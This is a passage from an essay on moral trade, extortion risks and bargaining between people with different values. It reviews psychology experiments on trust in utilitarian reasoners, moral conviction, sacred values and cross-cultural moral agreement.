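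In most of the cases Forethought checked, dividing wealth among many people increased spending on shared goods if those people could coordinate. If they couldn't, dividing wealth sometimes reduced that spending, because a million moderately rich people can spend more on themselves than one very rich person before running out of things they want. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for.

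The good that people share may also be narrow or even bad. Someone who values a benefit to her nation a hundred times as much as a benefit to the world would gain more from an agreement with a billion compatriots than from one with all ten billion people on Earth. A group might also agree to fund excessive punishment for wrongdoers.

### Whether trade could lead to a near-best future

*Convergence and Compromise* asks what follows if, as *No Easy Eutopia* argues, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect most people to come to share the right values. They suspect some of today's agreement comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

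They place more hope in a minority who find the right values and trade for what they want. A rich collector can buy most of the Roman coins that bear Julius Caesar's portrait, even though he owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, if most people cared little about the welfare of conscious digital beings, a minority who cared a lot could pay them to treat such beings well. Advanced AI might also find deals that people would miss and make contracts that nobody could break. MacAskill once guessed that humanity, if it survived, would achieve less than 1% of the value it could. Partly because of these arguments, he now guesses 5–10%.

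Trade can't help a minority that has nothing to offer, so it works less well when a few people hold all the power. A majority can also ban what a minority wants most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit, though a hedonist might consider them the best goods money can buy.

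The most serious danger is extortion. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he pays for something he thinks worthless. An ordinary trade benefits both sides, but extortion leaves Bob worse off whether he pays or not, and the animals also suffer if Alice carries out the threat. Precise values could make this worse, because if Bob spells out how much he values different outcomes in order to trade, Alice can also see what he most wants to avoid.

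The table gives MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough view of whether trade would lead to a mostly great future if people carried out even a small share of such threats.

| How value works | If people carry out some threats | If they carry out none |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, good and bad offset each other, bad doesn't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, good and bad offset each other, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
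| Upper limit, good and bad count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit, bad doesn't weigh much more | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| No upper limit, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Doubtful |

One reply is that most societies already allow trade and forbid extortion, and future ones could do the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure every group would accept or obey such a law, since groups that expected to profit from threats would have a reason to resist it. Enforcers would also have to tell threats from offers. Someone who starts eating meat in order to be paid to stop is making a threat, but he asks for the same payment as someone who has always eaten meat and offers to stop.

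Bob could also refuse on principle ever to pay. If Alice believed him, she would gain nothing by threatening him. But if she didn't, she might carry out the threat, and he would have to let the animals suffer to keep his policy. The Forethought paper on moral public goods suggests that people who cooperate will probably gain by their own values, even allowing for threats. It makes an exception for those who care mainly about preventing suffering, because they bear the risk of threats and get less of the benefit from cooperation. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem closely. Researchers also publish little about it, because discussing threats may encourage people to make them.

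### Bargaining with incomplete values

Someone whose ranking of outcomes has gaps can often bargain without an exact price. Suppose Victoria can say only that a year of Paul's vegetarianism is worth between $300 and $900 given to the poor. She should accept if he asks for $200 and refuse if he asks for $1,000. At $500, her values don't rank the deal against the status quo, so she may choose either. If Paul would accept anything above $150, any price between $150 and $300 clearly suits them both.

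Ord notes that people can identify the deals both sides prefer to the status quo without measuring how much better those deals are, and that this is still possible, though less tidy, when some options can't be compared. Coin tosses and side payments require more than a ranking of outcomes. To choose between a certain compromise and an even chance of victory, people need to know how much better one outcome is than another, and they also need this to apply Nash's rule for dividing the gains. Incomplete values are therefore a bigger obstacle to finding a fair or efficient deal than to finding an acceptable one.

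They can also make someone frustrating to deal with. If Paul asks for $500 and then lowers his price to $480, Victoria may still be unable to rank the offer, and he may think she is holding out for more. She also has to keep track of what she has given up, to avoid the money pump.

These problems are manageable unless the gap is wide enough to cover every offer the other side could make. Some people who refuse to bargain have no gap at all. For example, a man who puts preventing torture ahead of everything else knows exactly what he would accept in exchange for allowing some of it, and that is only less torture elsewhere. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value.

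## Experiments on trust, moral conviction and willingness to compromise

Nobody seems to have given some groups a weak definition of the good and others a strong one, set them all the same joint project, and compared how well they worked together. That would be the most direct test of how the strength of a definition affects cooperation. Researchers have instead studied whether people trust someone who would harm one person to help many, what happens when people refuse to bargain over a value, and how far different societies agree about what is good.

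### Trust in people who would sacrifice one to save five

A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Adam could save them by pushing a very large stranger off a footbridge and into its path, which would kill the stranger. Most people say he shouldn't. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told Americans recruited online how another person had answered this puzzle, then had them play a trust game with that person. In a trust game, the first player gets a small sum and decides how much of it to send to the second. The experimenters multiply the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to give back, so sending money pays only if the second player is trustworthy.

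When 144 people played for real money, they sent 59% of the money to a partner who had said that killing is just wrong, and 40% to a partner who had said that it is better to save five lives than one. When asked which partner they would rather play with, 74% chose the one who had said that killing is just wrong.

Other dilemmas gave different results.

| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to a partner who rejects the killing | Sent to a partner who accepts it |
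|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the stranger off the bridge | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Diverting the trolley to a track with one worker on it | 122 | 53% | 59% (no reliable difference) |
| Stabbing a trapped soldier who begs his leader not to leave him to torturers | 145 | 51% | 64% |

Everett and colleagues think people distrust anyone who would use a person merely as a tool. The stranger's body stops the trolley, whereas the worker on the other track dies as a side effect, and killing the soldier respects what he seems to want. The soldier's case is weaker evidence than the others because the partner who approved of stabbing him said it would reduce his suffering. A utilitarian could give the same reason, so we can't tell whether people trusted that partner for respecting the soldier's wishes or for caring about his pain.

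In another of these experiments, with 292 people, participants thought better of the moral character of someone who would push the stranger if that person had found the decision very difficult, but they didn't send significantly more money.

FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one direct replication of the main result, by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets in 2017, and records it as successful. *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025) reported that people cooperate less with someone who makes utilitarian judgements, especially when the harm involves personal force, as pushing does. The stronger effect with personal force is consistent with the smaller gap in the trapdoor case.

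### Harming one person and favouring strangers

Utilitarians accept at least two things that most people don't. One is instrumental harm, which means harming an innocent person when this produces a better outcome overall. Another is impartial beneficence, which means giving a stranger's welfare the same weight as a friend's or relative's. The trolley experiments test only the first. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) tested both in four experiments with 2,086 people.

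The scenarios for impartial beneficence were choices between family and strangers. In one, a grandmother has won $2,000 and can either pay for her grandson's car repairs or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. In another, an engineer can spend the weekend with her lonely mother or help to rebuild houses after a flood. The second experiment had 953 participants, who rated a partner in various roles on a scale from 1 to 7 and could send up to 30 cents in a trust game.

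| | Partner rejects killing one to save more | Partner accepts it | Partner would help family | Partner would help strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cents sent | 20.1 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| As a friend | 5.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| As a spouse | 5.3 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| As a boss | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| As a political leader | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Partners who accepted the killing did worse in every row of the table. Those who chose strangers over family did no worse in the trust game, but participants in all four experiments thought they would make worse friends and spouses. In the first two experiments, participants also thought the impartial person would make a better political leader, but in the last two they saw no difference.

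The impartial partner in this experiment said that bringing more happiness to more people was more important than any duties to a grandson. A beneficentrist needn't say that, since she could give part of the money to strangers and spend the rest on the car. None of the experiments offered participants a partner like this, so the lower ratings may reflect the impartial partner's dismissal of family duties more than her concern for strangers.

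The stakes for the family also seem to matter. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, recruited 1,378 people through a Chinese survey platform for three experiments. In their scenario, a firefighter can carry only one person out of a collapsing building, and must choose between his mother and a peace negotiator whose work could save many lives. In the second experiment, participants invested 6.1 out of 10 tokens in a partner who would save the mother, and 4.4 in one who would save the negotiator. They had invested more than that, between 5.6 and 5.9 tokens, in a partner they knew nothing about. In a game where four players contributed to a common pot, the gap was much smaller, at 55.8 tokens against 51.5 out of 100.

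Participants in these experiments saw the impartial partner as colder but no less competent. In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues also measured how much participants themselves favoured impartiality. Most of the difference in how participants treated the two partners came from those who scored low, while those who scored high treated both about equally.

It isn't clear why the American participants sent an impartial partner as much money as a partial one while the Chinese participants didn't. The whole explanation may be that leaving a mother to die is far worse than leaving a car unrepaired, but the countries and the games also differed.

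### Leaders in a pandemic

The largest study, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), examined these questions in a real emergency rather than in trolley problems. Everett and Colombatto led a team that surveyed 23,929 people in 22 countries in November and December 2020. Participants read what a leader had said about a current dispute. Three disputes involved instrumental harm: whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first, whether to consider lifting lockdowns despite the risk to vulnerable people, and whether to make people carry tracking devices. The other two, one about medicine and one about protective equipment, involved impartial beneficence: whether a country should send these supplies wherever they would do the most good or keep them for its own citizens.

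Participants rated their trust in the leader on a scale from 1 to 7. They also voted on which of two leaders should control a real donation to UNICEF, knowing that the chosen leader could keep some of the money.

| | Trust in the utilitarian leader | Trust in the other leader | Votes for the utilitarian leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 3.35 | 4.95 | 28% |
| Impartial beneficence | 4.51 | 3.98 | 60% |

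The same pattern appeared in all 22 countries, though its size varied. Votes for the leader who accepted harm ranged from about 15% to 40%, depending on the dispute.

The evidence that leaders gain votes by endorsing impartiality is weaker than the evidence that they lose votes by endorsing harm. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds and their own views on each policy, the researchers estimated that the impartial leader would get 50% of the votes, which is no advantage, and the leader who accepted harm would get 21%. One of the two preplanned statistical models narrowly missed its strict threshold for the voting result, although all the alternatives gave results in the same direction. Nearly half the participants failed a comprehension check on the voting task, but including them made little difference. The leaders were also anonymous and invented, whereas real voters usually know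 something about a politician's record.

Impartiality also meant something different here, because the choice was between foreigners and fellow citizens rather than between strangers and a grandson. A woman might want her prime minister to send vaccines abroad and still want her husband to save her before strangers.

So people who hold a totalising view lose trust most clearly for being willing to override anyone's rights to get a better total. They also lose trust, mainly in close relationships, for making no exception for duties to friends and family. Their concern for distant people does little damage by itself and may help a leader. None of these researchers told participants whether a partner could rank every possible outcome, or how precisely she defined the good. I expect that a satisficer who was willing to push the stranger would lose about as much trust as a maximiser, and that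 someone with a complete ranking who would never use people in that way would lose very little.

### Distrust of utilitarians or distrust of disagreement

Most people reject pushing the stranger, so in the trolley experiments the distrusted partner was usually also the one who disagreed with the participant. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, tried to separate the effect of the partner's answer from the effect of disagreement. In their dilemma, gas is leaking into a room of patients in a military hospital, and a doctor can save them by venting it into a room with one soldier in it. They wrote 32 versions, varying details such as the number of patients and whether the gas was lethal. Each of the 930 participants they analysed saw eight versions, with a different partner's answer to each.

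Participants who would vent the gas rated a partner who agreed with them 1.22 points higher on a five-point scale of trust than one who didn't. Participants who would not vent it also rated a partner who agreed with them higher, by 0.79 points. Most participants favoured venting the gas, so on average they trusted the utilitarian partner, who would vent it, more than the one who wouldn't.

If those two figures held for every dilemma, people would on average trust the utilitarian more whenever over 39% of them agreed with her. That fits the footbridge dilemma, where only about 30% would push. But over 70% agreed with her about diverting the trolley, and participants in the 2016 experiments still didn't rate her as more trustworthy. In most of the footbridge experiments, the minority who would push also showed no preference for partners who agreed with them. Agreement therefore explains much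 of the distrust, but probably not all of it.

Bostyn and colleagues also found that it made no detectable difference whether the harm was a means or a side effect, which counts against the explanation that people avoid those who would use others as tools. But the comparison held participants' own verdicts fixed, and those verdicts may depend on whether the harm is a means. The study also used only one basic scenario. The researchers excluded a third of the 1,400 people they recruited, mostly because of a comprehension question they later thought was confusing, though the results were nearly the same with everyone included.

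This gives Hana and Joel a practical reason to discuss bed nets rather than trolley problems. Each would learn that the other agrees about the case at hand, and they wouldn't lose trust over a dilemma neither will ever face.

### Whether the distrust is deserved

People may be wrong about whom to trust. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (2018), Capraro, Sippel and colleagues had 240 people play a trust game after hearing about the trapdoor version of the trolley problem. First players sent 69.2% of their money to partners who rejected the killing and 57.7% to partners who accepted it, according to Capraro and colleagues' *Correction* (2019). But the two kinds of partner were about equally trustworthy in how much they gave back. Only 72 people played that second role, so the study could easily have missed a small difference.

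The 2018 experiments included a prisoner's dilemma with 485 players. Players who had given the utilitarian answer, favouring the greater good, cooperated 77% of the time, and those who had rejected it 64%. The difference arose largely because players who rejected it cooperated with 73% of partners who had also rejected it, but with only 55% of those who had accepted it. Players who accepted it made no reliable distinction between the two kinds of partner. So distrust of people who maximise the good can reduce cooperation even when those people are willing to cooperate.

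Observers may also misread impartial people's feelings. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, which proposed the distinction between instrumental harm and impartial beneficence, notes that people think less of those who act impartially because they infer a lack of empathy. Yet in the paper's own surveys, impartial beneficence was closely associated with concern for others.

These results don't refute Karnofsky's prediction that committed maximisers would often make bad friends. The players were strangers who met once, and loyalty matters most between people who have known each other for years. Giving one answer to a trolley problem also doesn't make someone a committed maximiser. Someone who separates what makes an act right from how she makes decisions might approve of the push in theory and still keep every promise she makes.

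### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people hold a value so firmly that they won't weigh it against anything else. Psychologists call an attitude a moral conviction when someone experiences it as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (2025) illustrates this with support for legalising marijuana. One person favours legalisation because she enjoys the drug, another because most states near hers have legalised it, and a third because she thinks prohibition is wrong. Only the third has a moral conviction, and it may seem to her as plainly true as 2 + 2 = 4.

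In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis report four studies of how moral convictions affect the way people treat one another. They controlled for other kinds of attitude strength, such as how extreme or important an attitude was, and still found that people with stronger moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed, whether as friends or as shopkeepers. In one study, participants with stronger convictions also sat further away from someone who disagreed. In the last study, small groups had to agree on a procedure for settling a disputed issue. Groups whose members disagreed about something they held as a moral conviction showed less goodwill and had more trouble choosing a procedure.

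That last study is the closest to the missing experiment because it measured cooperation in actual groups. But it compared groups by their members' convictions about a single issue, and didn't vary how much of the good anyone had defined. The researchers also measured convictions instead of assigning them, so people who moralise an issue may be harder to work with for some other reason.

In *No Compromise* (2017), Timothy Ryan found a similar pattern in American politics. Across three studies, people with more moralised attitudes were more opposed to compromise, harsher on politicians who compromised, and readier to forgo material gains. This happened with economic issues as well as social ones, so one can't predict from a dispute's subject alone whether it will be hard to settle. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), a review of research in psychology and neuroscience, recommends caution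 about moralising issues such as vaccination and climate change, because doing so can make compromise harder. It also credits moral conviction with motivating people to take part in civic life.

Experiments by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007), reported in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, show what kind of offer people reject when asked to give up something they hold sacred. The researchers surveyed about 600 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. Each participant considered a hypothetical peace deal that required their side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some saw only that deal, while others saw it with either a material benefit, such as economic aid, or a symbolic concession in which the other side gave up something it held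 sacred.

Participants who thought their side should never give up the sacred value, whatever the benefit, reacted to the material offer with more anger and support for violence than to the original deal. The symbolic concession reduced both. Participants who were willing to weigh the value against others generally reacted less negatively when the deal included the material offer. The study suggests that adding money to an offer can make agreement less likely. It doesn't show that symbolic concessions would have produced a treaty, because the deals were hypothetical and less anger isn't the same as acceptance.

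Someone can hold a value absolutely without trying to maximise it. Suppose Hana wants as little animal suffering as possible. She should accept a new battery farm if this gets two identical ones closed. Someone who believes that nobody may ever cage a hen might refuse the deal, even though more hens will be caged without it. The settlers and refugees resembled the person who refuses. A maximiser can give up almost anything in exchange for enough of what she values. This makes her easier to bargain with, but also more willing to give up something her partner assumed was safe.

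The trust experiments therefore identify one obstacle to cooperation, people who recognise too few limits on what they would trade, and the studies of conviction identify another, people who refuse to trade at all. A moral trade needs a partner who does neither. Joel has to believe that Hana will keep her word even when breaking it would do more good, and Hana has to be willing to accept something in exchange for the chapel ceiling.

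### Shared directions with different weights

People can share many values without agreeing on how much each one matters. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property. The accounts showed whether people regarded the behaviour as good or bad in 962 cases, and in 961 of them people regarded it as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others.

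This is strong evidence of shared directions, but it has limits. The accounts depend on what ethnographers noticed and chose to write down, and a sentence about what "the people" of a society think can leave out those who disagreed. The researchers also counted only whether people approved of each behaviour, not what they did when two conflicted. The firefighter could approve of all seven and still not know whether to save his mother or the negotiator.

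In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website whom a driverless car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The researchers sorted countries into three broad clusters, and the strength of these preferences varied between them. The preference for the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which included many Asian countries, and stronger in the "Southern" one, which included much of Latin America. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. As in the example of the city council with four policies, people in these countries mostly agree on which way each consideration points but weigh it differently, so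 they could agree on how to rank some outcomes and would disagree about others.

The visitors had chosen to take part, and many were young, educated men, so their answers don't represent whole countries. They also had to choose one group or the other every time. Someone who thought neither outcome was better couldn't say so, and the researchers would have counted her guess as a preference.
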